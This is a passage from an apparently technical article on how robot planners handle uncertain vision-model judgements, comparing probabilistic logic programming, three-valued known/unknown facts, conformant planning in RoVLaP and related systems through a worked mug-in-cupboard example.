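Here φ(w) is 1 if the formula is true in w and 0 otherwise. With four facts there are 16 worlds, and the sum comes to 0.821. This is the chance that at least one option works, even if the robot can't tell which one.

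*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes a programming language with this built in. The programmer writes logical rules, and a neural network supplies the probabilities of some of the facts, called neural facts. The calculation is the same as in ProbLog, the older language that DeepProbLog extends, which the paper illustrates with a textbook example. Mary calls if she hears the alarm, and the alarm rings if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2). She hears it with probability 0.5. She calls in three kinds of world, those with only an earthquake (0.09), only a burglary (0.04) or both (0.01), so the probability of a call is 0.14.

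The program keeps the rules and facts that bear on the question, runs the network to fill in the missing probabilities, and rewrites everything as one logical formula. It then compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which gives the exact sum without listing the worlds one by one.

Compilation can require a great deal of computation. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no existing compiler can handle the rules of an ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku. Many systems therefore split a large formula into parts and multiply the parts' probabilities, which is the mistake in the hook example. When the parts share facts, the result "can be arbitrarily bad", according to the same paper. A robot with ten relevant facts has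 only 1,024 worlds to consider, so it doesn't need to split the formula.

### The dispute over independence

DeepProbLog handles the logic exactly but treats the neural facts as independent. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning, disagree about how much harm this assumption does. The dispute is mostly about training, where a network often gets no labels for individual facts and learns only from whether its answers fit a rule.

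Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. If a network gives the lamps independent probabilities r and g, it satisfies the rule with probability 1 − rg. This reaches 1 only if r or g is 0, so training pushes the network to become certain that one particular lamp is off, even without evidence about which. The network can't obey the rule while giving "only red" and "only green" a probability of 1/2 each. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that a similar bias towards certainty exists for logical rules in general.

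Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) replied in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the training setup caused the bias, because Van Krieken and colleagues had used only examples that obey the rule. The reply's experiments used handwritten ones and zeros to stand for lamps that are on or off. When the training data also included examples that break the rule, networks with independent outputs learned to read both lamps almost perfectly. Without those examples, the bias came back. They also pointed out that DeepProbLog can express any distribution, because a programmer can build dependent facts out of independent ones.

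*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) responds with a task in which better examples don't help. A network sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and learns only whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the answers right. In 20 training runs with independent outputs, every network solved the task, but 11 had learned the swapped digits and assigned them high confidence. When the digits differ, a network whose probabilities reflected the ambiguity would give "0 then 1" and "1 then 0" a probability of 0.5 each. Independent outputs can't do this, because giving each digit a 0.5 chance of being 0 or 1 gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25, including the two in which the digits are the same. A network that scored the combinations jointly did learn the right probabilities,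 though only with a specially chosen training objective. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that a DeepProbLog programmer can add the missing dependencies, but note that in practice the benchmark programs don't include them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2025 tutorial, supports their position and presents methods that drop the independence assumption.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call independence "a modelling choice". They accept van Krieken and colleagues' results for systems that make this choice, but not as a limit on neurosymbolic AI as a whole. That seems right, and little mathematical disagreement remains. But a robot that asks a VLM about one fact at a time and multiplies the confidence scores assumes independence, whether or not its designers considered it.

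The remedy depends on why the facts are dependent. Suppose the mug is in either the left or the right cupboard, and each has a score of 0.5. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 that it is in both and 0.25 that it is in neither. If the designer adds the constraint that it is in exactly one, renormalising restores the correct 50/50 split. No such constraint exists when the facts share a source of error, such as dim light or a misidentified object. The designer can then add the cause as a fact of its own, such as "the light is dim", and write rules that make the other facts depend on it, or label a few hundred scenes and count how often all five facts are right together.

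## Rounding scores to true, false or unknown

The simplest way to turn confidence scores into input for a planner is to count every fact that scores below a cut-off as false and the rest as true. In the mug task, cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8 both make all five facts true, and the planner receives no information about how uncertain each one is.

A cut-off above 0.5 also makes the result depend on how the designer named the facts. Suppose the cut-off is 0.8 and "shelf clear" scores 0.70. The fact becomes false, so the robot won't use the shelf. If the designer had used "shelf occupied" instead, its score of 0.30 would also become false, and the planner would treat the same shelf as free. A cut-off of 0.5 avoids this but accepts a shelf that scores 0.51.

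### Rounding in current systems

Researchers still build systems that round scores. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) starts from a belief that gives each fact a probability, and it requires the goal to hold with at least a chosen probability. However, the implemented system allows only probabilities of 0 and 1, and the paper leaves the graded version to future work. Its vision-language model fills in a structured list of objects and relations that contains no scores.

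The results are still good. On the *ViPlan* benchmark, SYMBOLIZER solved all of the simple and medium block tasks and 76% of the hard ones. It solved 92% of the simple household tasks, 88% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, but there it read the starting state from a text description instead of an image, and it had a simulator that computed the outcome of each action. Neither helps a robot judge a dim cupboard from a photograph. In a separate simulated kitchen with small, similar-looking objects, the F1 score for facts was 0.70 and the system solved 60% of the tasks.

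Azran and Keren tested a planner that received only the most likely state, based on calibrated scores from GPT-4.1. Its plans reached the goal in 16.7% of their block tasks and 70.7% of their grocery tasks. With perfect perception, the ceiling for the grocery tasks was 95%.

### Known true, known false, unknown

A cut-off also cannot represent facts the robot has not been able to check. Azran and colleagues describe a household robot that must bring a bowl to the sink while the bowl is in a closed cabinet. A system that has only true and false keeps planning to drive to a bowl it cannot see. It cannot represent that the bowl may be in the cabinet, so it has no reason to open the door.

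The usual remedy is a third value. Bonet and Geffner, in *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (2011), replace each fact P with two symbols, "known true" and "known false", which planning papers call K-fluents:

| P is known true | P is known false | Value of P |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| no | no | unknown |

Listing both symbols for the same fact would be a contradiction. An ordinary planner can use these symbols because each is either true or false. The closed-world assumption becomes useful, since a fact with neither symbol on the list counts as unknown instead of false.

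A system with numerical scores needs a rule for assigning the three values. In *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026), the system rounds a score to true or false only if it is at least a margin ε away from 0.5, and otherwise checks the fact. With ε = 0.4, scores of 0.90 and above become known true and scores of 0.10 and below become known false. In the mug task, "mug clean" at 0.85 becomes unknown and the other four facts are known. With ε = 0.3, all five are known, and the doubt about "mug clean" is lost again.

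Labelling each fact true, false or unknown gives a very compact description of what a robot knows. The mug task has 32 possible states, and the robot's knowledge could correspond to any of the more than four billion non-empty sets of them. Five three-valued facts distinguish only 3^5 = 243 cases. The information lost is mostly connections between facts, such as the mug being in either the left or the right cupboard. Bonet and Geffner therefore store such constraints separately, so that finding the left cupboard empty makes "mug in right cupboard" known. They prove that nothing is lost if the constraints hold throughout the task and no fact hidden at the start influences what an action does, though hidden facts may still be preconditions.

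### Planning to look

With K-fluents, the designer can require the robot to know a precondition before it acts. The action place-in(mug, cupboard) then needs "KClean+", the symbol for "known to be clean". If the mug's cleanliness is unknown, the robot first has to look into the mug:

```
(:action look-into
  :parameters   (?m - mug)
  :precondition (and (camera-above ?m)
                     (not (KClean+ ?m))
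                     (not (KClean- ?m)))
  :effect       (oneof (KClean+ ?m) (KClean- ?m)))
```

The two negated preconditions restrict the action to mugs whose cleanliness is unknown. Its effect is one of two outcomes, and a classical planner can't handle an action with an open outcome. The designer therefore splits it into two actions with one outcome each:

```
(:action look-into-finds-clean
  ; parameters and preconditions as above
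  :effect (KClean+ ?m))

(:action look-into-finds-dirty
  ; parameters and preconditions as above
  :effect (KClean- ?m))
```

This is called optimistic determinization, because the planner can pick whichever outcome suits the goal. Here it picks the first and returns a plan to move the camera above the mug, find it clean, pick it up and place it in the cupboard. Both versions run the same camera routine on the robot. If the mug turns out dirty, the system records "KClean-" and plans again. The new plan washes the mug if the domain includes a washing action; otherwise the planner returns failure and the mug stays on the counter.

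Brafman and Shani (2014) note that reducing the problem to classical planning in this way lets a system use existing planners and benefit as they improve. Bonet and Geffner's version solved 462 of 545 test problems, in which an agent explores a grid whose contents it only partly knows. One solved problem had 18 balls of unknown colour and position, giving more than 10^45 possible starting states.

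Bonet and Geffner also prove that the loop of planning, looking and replanning ends at the goal, because each observation makes at least one more fact known, known facts stay known, and there are only finitely many facts. The proof assumes that the robot can always get back from wherever it has gone. They warn that optimism is a poor strategy when it can't. For example, a robot that assumes the mug is in the next room may go through a door that locks behind it.

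### BKLVA

Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, combine this method with a VLM in a system called BKLVA. It works in a loop:

1. A language model translates an instruction, such as to put all empty cups in the bin, into a logical goal.
2. The VLM, GPT-4o, judges the facts in the current camera images, and the system updates its list of known facts.
3. The planner Fast Downward makes a plan, using the split observation actions.
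4. The robot carries out the next action and takes new images.
5. If the outcome matches the plan, the robot continues. If it doesn't, or if a new object has appeared, the system plans again.

The loop ends when the known facts satisfy the goal or the planner finds no plan.

BKLVA gets its three values from a model's answers to two yes/no questions about a fact, rather than from a score. The questions are, for example, whether the bowl is known to be empty and whether it is known not to be. The prompt includes an instruction to answer no if the answer is not known, so two noes mean "unknown". The cut-off is therefore inside the model, where an engineer can't set it to 0.9. One prompt also includes the hint that a single colour inside a container is a sign that it is empty, but a white mug full of milk would meet that criterion.

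Zhao and colleagues built three test tasks from real photographs, where each action determines which photographs the system receives next. In the cup task, everything is visible from the start. In drawer cleaning, the robot has to open a drawer to find out what is in it, and then clear it. In weight sorting, it has to take sealed boxes out of storage, weigh them and throw away the empty ones, which takes at least 14 actions. The success rates over ten runs per task were:

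| Method | Cups | Drawer cleaning | Weight sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| random actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VLM writes the plan | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| VLM describes the images, language model plans | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| VLM labels the facts, language model plans | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| BKLVA | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 44% to 97%. The gap to the other methods is still too large to be chance. But it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the "unknown" value, because BKLVA is the only method in the table with a classical planner, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the same planner with facts rounded to true or false. Some of the gain may come from not using a language model to plan 14 steps ahead.

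In the cup task, BKLVA looked only when it had to. It took the shortest path every time, while the other methods added unnecessary steps. It was less efficient at drawer cleaning, where the shortest path was on average 40% as long as the one it took in successful runs. BKLVA also ran on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a demonstration without a success rate. The robot inspected three cups from above and threw away the empty ones.

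### When a known fact is wrong

Zhao and colleagues assume that every observation is correct and that a known fact never returns to unknown. Suppose the VLM sees the mug from the side and reports that it is clean, although coffee has dried on the bottom. The mug's cleanliness now counts as known, and the look-into action requires it to be unknown, so the planner can no longer plan to look inside. The error is corrected only if the mug happens to come into view again and the VLM confidently gives the opposite answer. If the second answer is "unknown", the mug stays "known clean".

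The authors reply that replanning, which happens outside the planning model, deals with incorrect or unexpected observations. This works when an error causes visible trouble. In an example from Azran and colleagues, a VLM mistakes a radio behind the robot's gripper for the book it should be holding. The mistake becomes apparent when the robot reaches the shelf, and the system makes a new plan after one wasted trip.

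The dirty mug, however, goes into the cupboard as easily as a clean one, and the system records a success. Optimistic planning makes such errors particularly hard to catch, because the plan is already based on the robot finding a clean mug when it looks, and a wrong "clean" matches that expectation. A wrong "dirty" does trigger a new plan, but that plan treats the dirt as certain, so the robot washes a clean mug or gives up. Replanning also can't undo an accident like the one with the glass jar. In a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system ignores perceptual noise and degrees of belief, and they suggest giving facts probabilities.

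Qu also keeps the three values but stores the model's guesses separately from facts that the robot has checked. A guess can rule out a candidate plan, but the robot runs a plan only if every precondition is a checked fact or follows from checked facts. If the starting facts are correct, the plan is feasible with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the checks' error rates. For three checks that are each wrong at most 2% of the time, that probability is at least 0.94. If the robot gets its starting facts from a VLM, the sum would also have to include the error rates of those facts.

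*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) drops the rule that known facts stay known. If the simulated moon rover acts and can't confirm the result, the affected fact goes back to undecided. An irreversible action needs every precondition to be known true, while a reversible one can go ahead if no precondition is known false. Under these rules, the mug robot could pick up the mug while a precondition was still undecided, but it could not put the mug on a shelf that might hold a glass.

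In 21,000 simulated trials with correct observations, the rover never took an irreversible action on a false precondition when only reversible actions could run on assumptions. When irreversible actions could also run on assumptions, the rover took one on a false precondition in about 7% of trials. In 616 of the 2,033 trials where this second rule went wrong, an inconclusive check had left the fact undecided. Requiring known preconditions for every action was as safe as the first rule, but it was slower and sometimes left the rover stuck. The rover couldn't read a label with its gripper full, and it couldn't empty the gripper without knowing that a surface was free.

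Huang and colleagues also introduced errors into some of the observations. There were no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5% and four in 1,000 at 10%. Hazardous actions were rare because a wrong observation is dangerous only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action. But these errors were random flips of individual readings. A VLM that misjudges a mug because of its glaze will probably misjudge it again on a second look, so the figures may be too optimistic for a robot that relies on a VLM.

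### What three values lose

Suppose the robot needs one clean mug, and the two on the counter score 0.51 and 0.79 for "clean". With a margin of 0.4, both scores become "unknown", so the planner has no basis for choosing which mug to check first. If the scores are calibrated, it takes 1.21 looks on average to find a clean mug or check both when the robot starts with the mug that scored 0.79, and 1.49 when it starts with the other.

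The loss is more serious for facts that count as known. Suppose the robot looks into the original mug and confirms with certainty that it is clean. All five facts now count as known, so the planner has nothing left to check. But the other four facts still have scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.92, and if they are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.80.

Marking a fact as unknown also helps little when the robot can't look to check it. Azran and Keren tested a method that leaves low-confidence facts open and searches for a plan that works whether they are true or false. It succeeded in 16.8% of the block tasks and 73.3% of the grocery tasks, hardly more than planning from the single most likely state. When they instead ranked whole states by probability and planned for as many of the most likely ones as possible, success rose to 32.6% and 80.0%.

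## Planning for several possible states at once

Planning for the most likely states, as Azran and Keren did, requires a rule for choosing a set of starting states and a planner that accepts that set. Researchers had worked on both long before anyone connected a planner to a VLM.

### Beliefs and conformant plans

A belief is a probability distribution over the states the world may be in. For the mug task, if the five facts are treated as independent, the belief assigns 0.676 to the state in which all of them are true and divides the remaining 0.324 among the other 31 states.

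A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in a given set, without any observations along the way. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines it as a sequence that is a valid classical plan for each possible starting state considered separately. For example, a robot that doesn't know whether a mug is clean can plan to wash it either way.

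Covering all 32 states is too much to ask, because in some of them the mug isn't on the counter and could be anywhere. Conformant probabilistic planning therefore asks only for a plan that succeeds with at least a chosen probability. Domshlak and Hoffmann (2011), in *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting*, define such a task by its actions, an initial belief, a goal G and a threshold θ. A sequence of actions counts as a plan if

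$$b_{\text{after}}(G) \ge \theta$$

where b_after is the belief that results from applying the actions to the initial belief.

Their running example has a robot and a block, each at one of two locations. The block starts at the second location with probability 0.35, and we can take the goal to be that it ends up there. If the robot and the block are both at the first location, carrying the block across succeeds with probability 0.7. With probability 0.2 the robot arrives without the block, and with probability 0.1 nothing happens. If they are not both there, the action has no effect. The robot can't check the result, but it can drive back and try again:

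| Actions | Probability that the block is at the second location |
|---|---|
| none | 0.350 |
| carry | 0.791 |
| carry, drive back, carry | 0.937 |
| carry, drive back, carry, drive back, carry | 0.981 |

With θ = 0.75 one action is enough, and with θ = 0.95 the robot needs five. No number of actions brings the probability to 1.

Domshlak and Hoffmann's planner, Probabilistic-FF, stores the belief as a weighted logical formula instead of listing the states. It uses weighted model counting to calculate the probability of the goal after each candidate sequence of actions. It found plans of 100 steps in problems with billions of states, whereas earlier planners had managed 15 to 20 steps with about a hundred states.

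### What observations cost

A robot following a conformant plan washes the mug even when one glance would show that it is clean. The standard model for a robot that can look and react is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) defines a POMDP as having states, actions with random outcomes, and a set of observations, one of which the robot receives in each state. The solution is a policy, which chooses the next action based on everything the robot has done and observed so far. For the mug, a policy might be to look inside, wash the mug if the robot sees a stain, and otherwise put it away. If there is only one possible observation, looking reveals nothing, and the policy reduces to a fixed sequence of actions.

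Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, gives the worst-case cost of deciding whether a plan exists:

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| one known starting state, predictable actions | PSPACE-complete |
| several possible states, no observations, certain success | EXPSPACE-complete |
| several possible states, some observations, success with probability 1 | 2-EXP-complete |
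| random outcomes, success with at least a chosen probability | undecidable |

The first class needs memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The second needs memory that grows exponentially, and the third may need time that grows doubly exponentially. The second class needs more memory than the first because the planner searches through sets of states instead of single states, and n facts allow 2^n states but 2^(2^n) sets of states.

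The last row means that no algorithm can settle every case, with or without observations. The block example illustrates why, since another attempt always raises the probability a little. In general, a planner can't calculate a length beyond which longer plans stop helping. Asadi and colleagues note that even approximating the best achievable probability is undecidable. The question becomes decidable, though still hard, if the policy may use only a fixed amount of memory.

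So leaving out observations does not by itself make probabilistic planning tractable. Assuming that actions always have their stated effects also helps, because all the uncertainty is then about the starting state. This leaves only finitely many sets of states to consider, and existing conformant planners can search them. Other robotics groups include observations despite the extra computation and plan online, using the current belief to choose the next action instead of computing a complete policy. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) describes one such system, Tru-POMDP, in which a language model generates hypotheses about the hidden parts of the scene.

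### Choosing the states

Azran and colleagues use conformant planning in RoVLaP (Robust Vision-Language Planning). RoVLaP relies on a result that Taig and Brafman (2013) used for their own planner in *Compiling Conformant Probabilistic Planning Problems into Classical Planning*. When actions are predictable, a plan that succeeds with probability at least θ exists exactly when there is a conformant plan for some set of starting states whose total probability is at least θ. A system can therefore choose the set first and then use an ordinary conformant planner to find the plan.

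RoVLaP chooses the smallest set that reaches the threshold, which is the set of the most likely states. It finds them without listing all 2^n:

1. It rounds every fact at 0.5, which gives the most likely state, and puts that state on a waiting list.
2. It takes the most probable state off the list and adds it to the set, unless the state is impossible (the mug in two places, say).
3. It puts every state that differs from this one in a single fact on the list, if it hasn't been there before.
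4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities in the set add up to θ.

States come off the list in order of probability because any state can be reached from the most likely one by changing one fact at a time, and no such change raises the probability. For the mug, the first four are:

| State | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| all five facts true | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| mug dirty | 0.119 | 0.795 |
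| cupboard shut | 0.075 | 0.870 |
| shelf occupied | 0.059 | 0.929 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the first two states fall just short and the set has three.

### One plan for all of them

The original two-step plan fails in two of these three states. If the domain also has actions for opening the cupboard and washing the mug, a plan that works in all three is to open the cupboard, pick up the mug, wash it and put it away. The cupboard comes first because opening it takes a free hand.

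To find a plan that works whether the cupboard is open or closed, the planner must be allowed to use the open action in both states. In the household domain of Merler and colleagues, a container has to be closed before the robot can open it, so a planner that doesn't know whether it is closed can't use the action. Azran and colleagues dropped this precondition and made many effects conditional, so that an action does nothing when it isn't needed. The robot's motor routines then have to handle pulling on a door that is already open.

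The four-step plan also works when the mug is dirty and the cupboard is shut, a state outside the set with probability 0.013. If washing and opening always work, the plan fails only when the hand is full, the mug is missing or the shelf is occupied, so its success probability is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.92 = 0.883. The set's total of 0.870 is a lower bound on that probability. The plan takes two extra actions, and the washing is unnecessary 85% of the time.

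Two of Azran and colleagues' household tasks show the same kind of plan. For the bowl that may be in a closed cabinet, RoVLaP's plan opens the cabinet first, which works wherever the bowl is. For the book that the robot may already be holding, the plan places the book on the shelf, goes to the book, grasps it and places it on the shelf again. If the gripper was empty, the first placing does nothing. (The printed plan seems to be abridged. In the paper's domain file, driving to the book takes the shelf out of reach, so the robot would have to drive back before the last step.)

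### Is the true state in the set?

A plan for the three mug states is little use if the kitchen is in a fourth. Azran and colleagues prove a condition under which the set must contain the true state. For each fact, take the distance between its probability in the belief and its true value, 1 or 0, and add up these distances:

$$\delta = \sum_{f} \lvert \beta_f - s(f) \rvert$$

Here β_f is the probability of fact f and s(f) its true value. If δ < θ, the true state is in the set.

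The proof uses the union bound, which gives the true state a probability of at least 1 − δ. The states left out of the set have a total probability of at most 1 − θ. If the true state were among them, 1 − δ could be no larger than 1 − θ, so δ would be at least θ.

If all five mug facts are true, δ is the sum of the five doubts, 0.37, which is below 0.8. If the mug is actually dirty, the distance for "mug clean" is 0.85 instead of 0.15, so δ rises to 1.07 and the theorem no longer applies, even though the dirty-mug state is in the set. The same happens for every other state of the mug task. With these scores and a threshold of 0.8, the theorem covers only the state that a system would get by rounding each score to true or false. It can cover a state that rounding misses only if the misjudged facts had scores close to 0.5, so it gives no guarantee when perception is confidently wrong, which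 is when a robot most needs one.

The sum also includes every fact in the belief, even those the plan doesn't use. Suppose the system also asks the VLM about forty irrelevant facts, such as whether a radio is on the windowsill, and each probability is off by 0.02. These errors raise δ by 0.80 to 1.17, which leaves no guarantee.

This problem affects planning as well as the proof. The forty facts spread the probability over many more states, and the probability of the most likely state drops from 0.676 to 0.30. That state is still the first one in the set, but RoVLaP now needs about 290 states instead of three to reach 0.8. In one of them, only the shelf is occupied. If the robot cannot clear a shelf, no plan covers the whole set, and a task that has a good plan appears to have none. A designer should therefore query only the facts that the goal and the available actions depend on. Azran and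 colleagues mention restricting the queries in this way, mainly to save time, since each fact requires one call to the VLM and these calls take up most of the running time.

### When to make a new plan

RoVLaP takes a new image after every action and updates its belief, combining the new scores with the old ones. A system that compares each new judgement with what the plan predicts may replan constantly, because a VLM can change its answer from one image to the next. RoVLaP makes a new plan in three situations:

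- **The plan has become improbable.** The system works out how probable its set of states still is, allowing for the actions already taken, and replans if the figure is below θ.
- **The next action is unsafe.** An action is safe if its preconditions hold in every state of the set.
- **The plan has run out.** The robot has carried out every action, but the goal's probability is still below θ.

Suppose the robot has opened the cupboard and the next image confirms the open door with a score of 0.90. If "mug on counter" now scores 0.40, down from 0.97, the belief in that fact falls to 0.96, the states in the set have a combined probability of about 0.86, and the robot continues with its plan. If the score is 0.10, the belief falls to 0.78 and the combined probability to about 0.70, and the system replans. A system that rounded the latest score would replan in both cases.

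Azran and colleagues intend the unsafe-action check for cases where the VLM's confidence is high at first but drops as the robot gets closer. If several uncertain views lower the probability of "shelf clear" to 0.70, a set of states with a total probability of 0.8 has to include one where the shelf is occupied, so putting the mug down counts as unsafe. The check only works if the system recomputes the set from the latest belief, because the planner has already verified every precondition in the original set. The printed algorithm doesn't show this step. In an earlier version, *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) say only that the system replans from the current belief when an action is unsafe.

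According to a theorem in the paper, RoVLaP's probability of an unsafe action is lower than that of a system that plans from the single most likely state, by at least θ minus the probability of that state. For the mug, this minimum would be 0.8 − 0.676 = 0.124. The actual difference is 0.207, since the two-step plan meets a false precondition with probability 0.324 and the four-step plan with probability 0.117.

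However, the proof assumes that a plan made for the most likely state is unsafe in every other state, which isn't true. For example, adding an irrelevant fact, "radio on", with a score of 0.60 lowers the probability of the most likely state to 0.41. According to the theorem, the difference should then be at least 0.39, but both plans are as safe as before, so it is still 0.21. RoVLaP is probably safer in most tasks, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much.

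### Results in the household

Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on household tasks from the benchmark of Merler and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 as the VLM. The original benchmark supplies the true values of facts about objects the robot can't see, but Azran and colleagues withheld these values. The baselines are the two approaches the benchmark compares, a VLM that writes the plan and a deterministic grounder that treats each fact as either true or false.

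| Method | Simple (15 tasks) | Medium (14 tasks) | Hard (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM writes the plan | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| deterministic grounder | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0% |
| RoVLaP | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |

The task counts come from the benchmark's appendix, and the percentages match them exactly. RoVLaP solved 13, 8 and 6 tasks, and the grounder solved 6, 3 and 0.

The individual success rates are very uncertain because the samples are small. Eight successes in 14 are compatible with a true rate from 29% to 82%, and six in nine with 30% to 93%. RoVLaP's lead over the grounder on the medium tasks alone could be chance. Its lead on the hard tasks over the VLM that writes its own plans, which solved three of the nine, could be chance too. Across all 38 tasks, RoVLaP succeeded on 27, the grounder on 9 and the direct planner on 7, and gaps that large are very unlikely to be chance.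 Still, the tasks are variations on a few chores, such as sorting books and putting away toys, so they provide less evidence than 38 unrelated tasks would.

Azran and colleagues left out 37 of the benchmark's 75 tasks because the conformant planner sometimes ran on without returning either a plan or a failure. They note that the results played no part in this choice. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of perception, but a kitchen robot using the same planner would still face this problem. If all the excluded tasks counted as failures, RoVLaP's success rate would be 36%.

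RoVLaP also called its planner less often, 1.9 times per hard task compared with 10.3 for the grounder. It averaged 13.2 actions per hard task, while the shortest solutions average about 11.4.

It is less clear that planning for several states produced these gains. On simple tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid 66.7% of the time and the grounder's 40.0%. The two were level on medium tasks (50.0%) and hard tasks (22.2%). If covering several starting states were the main advantage, RoVLaP's first plans should have been better there as well. Much of the improvement on longer tasks presumably comes from remembering earlier images and from not abandoning a plan after one odd answer. Testing a system with the same memory and replanning rules that planned only from the most likely state would settle the question, but Azran and colleagues did not do this.

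### When no plan covers the set

Raising the mug's threshold to 0.9 adds a fourth state to the set, in which the shelf is occupied. If the robot can't clear shelves, no plan works in all four states. RoVLaP then searches for the largest threshold at which a plan exists. Here the search ends at 0.870, just before the fourth state enters the set, and the robot carries out the four-step plan.

Because the search can lower the threshold to find a plan, the designer's setting is no longer a requirement. A designer who asked for 0.9, perhaps because there may be glasses on the shelf, gets a robot that acts on a guarantee of 0.870. That might be fine in an emptier cupboard, but the search lowers the threshold in the same way however serious a mistake would be. The threshold can keep falling until the plan has to work only for the most likely state, and a system that plans for one state is rounding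 again. The inclusion theorem also weakens, because δ now has to be smaller than the lowered threshold. If the search ended at 0.35, the mug's 0.37 would no longer be small enough. Azran and colleagues do not report the starting threshold or how often the search lowered it, so the success rates can't show whether the robot met the confidence level originally set.

Lowering the threshold can also be unnecessary. Suppose the designer asks for 0.88. The three most likely states have a total probability of only 0.870, so RoVLaP adds the state in which the shelf is occupied and finds no plan. But the four-step plan succeeds with probability 0.883, which meets the requirement. RoVLaP would find it by instead adding the state in which the mug is dirty and the cupboard is shut. Taig and Brafman's result guarantees that some set of states works whenever a good enough plan exists, but not that it is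 the set of the most likely states. With the forty irrelevant facts included, the search would end at a threshold of about 0.39, even though the plan it finds still succeeds with probability 0.883.

One remedy is to choose the states differently. Taig and Brafman (2014), in *A Relevance-Based Compilation Method for Conformant Probabilistic Planning*, drop the uncertainty that makes planning hardest, as long as the dropped states have a total probability of at most 1 − θ. In one of their examples, trucks and a plane with unknown starting locations deliver ten packages. The method first narrows down where the plane may be, because the plane matters for all ten packages and each truck for only one. Combined with existing conformant planners, the method solved several problems that earlier planners had failed to solve within 30 minutes. It can also miss a plan, because it does not try every possible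 set of states.

A simpler repair would keep RoVLaP's selection and add a check after planning. The system would add up the probabilities of all the states in which the plan works, including those outside the selected set, and compare the sum with the designer's original threshold. For the mug, the sum is 0.883, with or without the irrelevant facts. The robot would go ahead if the threshold were 0.88 and refuse if it were 0.9.

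Even then, the threshold limits only how often the plan may fail, not what happens when it does. Probabilistic-FF also requires every action's preconditions to hold in all possible states, including those from which the plan misses the goal. Under that rule, the robot can't put the mug in the cupboard at any threshold, because the shelf might be occupied. Taig and Brafman drop the rule because it conflicts with accepting some failures, though they concede that it may make sense where acting on a false precondition could be catastrophic. RoVLaP checks preconditions only in the states it has selected. In the 8% of cases where something is standing on the shelf, nothing in the plan stops the robot from pushing the mug into it, though a later image may trigger a new plan in time.

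## How doubt grows over the steps of a plan

The success probability of 0.883 for the four-step mug plan assumes that every action works. In practice, a robot can drop things, and a vision model can misread the images it takes during the plan. Doubt about the starting facts, failed actions and misread images affect a plan differently, though they are often all called compounding error. Doubt about the starting facts enters once, before the robot moves, while each added action is another chance of failure. A misread image doesn't itself make an action fail, but it can lead the system to abandon a good plan or continue a bad one.

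### Starting facts count once

Suppose the robot has to put three mugs into the same cupboard, and "cupboard open" has a score of 0.90. All three placing actions need this fact. If the door is open for the first mug, it is still open for the third, so the probability that it is open for all three actions is 0.90. A system that attaches the score to each action and multiplies would wrongly get 0.90³ = 0.729, or 0.35 with ten mugs.

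This holds only while the fact stays true. If there is a 1% chance that someone shuts the door between one mug and the next, the probability that the door is open for all three mugs is 0.90 × 0.99² = 0.882. The starting doubt still counts once, and only the chance that someone has shut the door grows with the length of the plan.

### Actions that fail

Now split the job with one mug into six actions: drive to the counter, grasp the mug, lift it, carry it to the cupboard, set it down and let go. If each action works with probability 0.95 when its preconditions hold, all six work with probability 0.95⁶ = 0.735. The five starting facts are all true with probability 0.676, as calculated earlier, so the plan success probability is

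$$0.676 \times 0.95^6 \approx 0.497$$

The plan fails about half the time, even though every fact scores at least 0.85 and every action is at least 95% reliable. The starting facts account for slightly more of the doubt than the actions do, but the actions would account for more if the plan had eight or more of them.

The calculation assumes that the facts are independent and that an action's chance of success doesn't depend on how the earlier ones went. The second assumption is often wrong, since a robot that has lifted the mug without trouble probably has a good grip and is less likely to drop it on the way. The product is exact if each factor is the action's chance of success given that everything before it went right. But engineers usually test actions separately, which gives an average over good and bad grips. Without any assumption of independence, the bounds from the earlier section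 put the plan's success probability anywhere between 0.33 and 0.85.

### How effects change doubt

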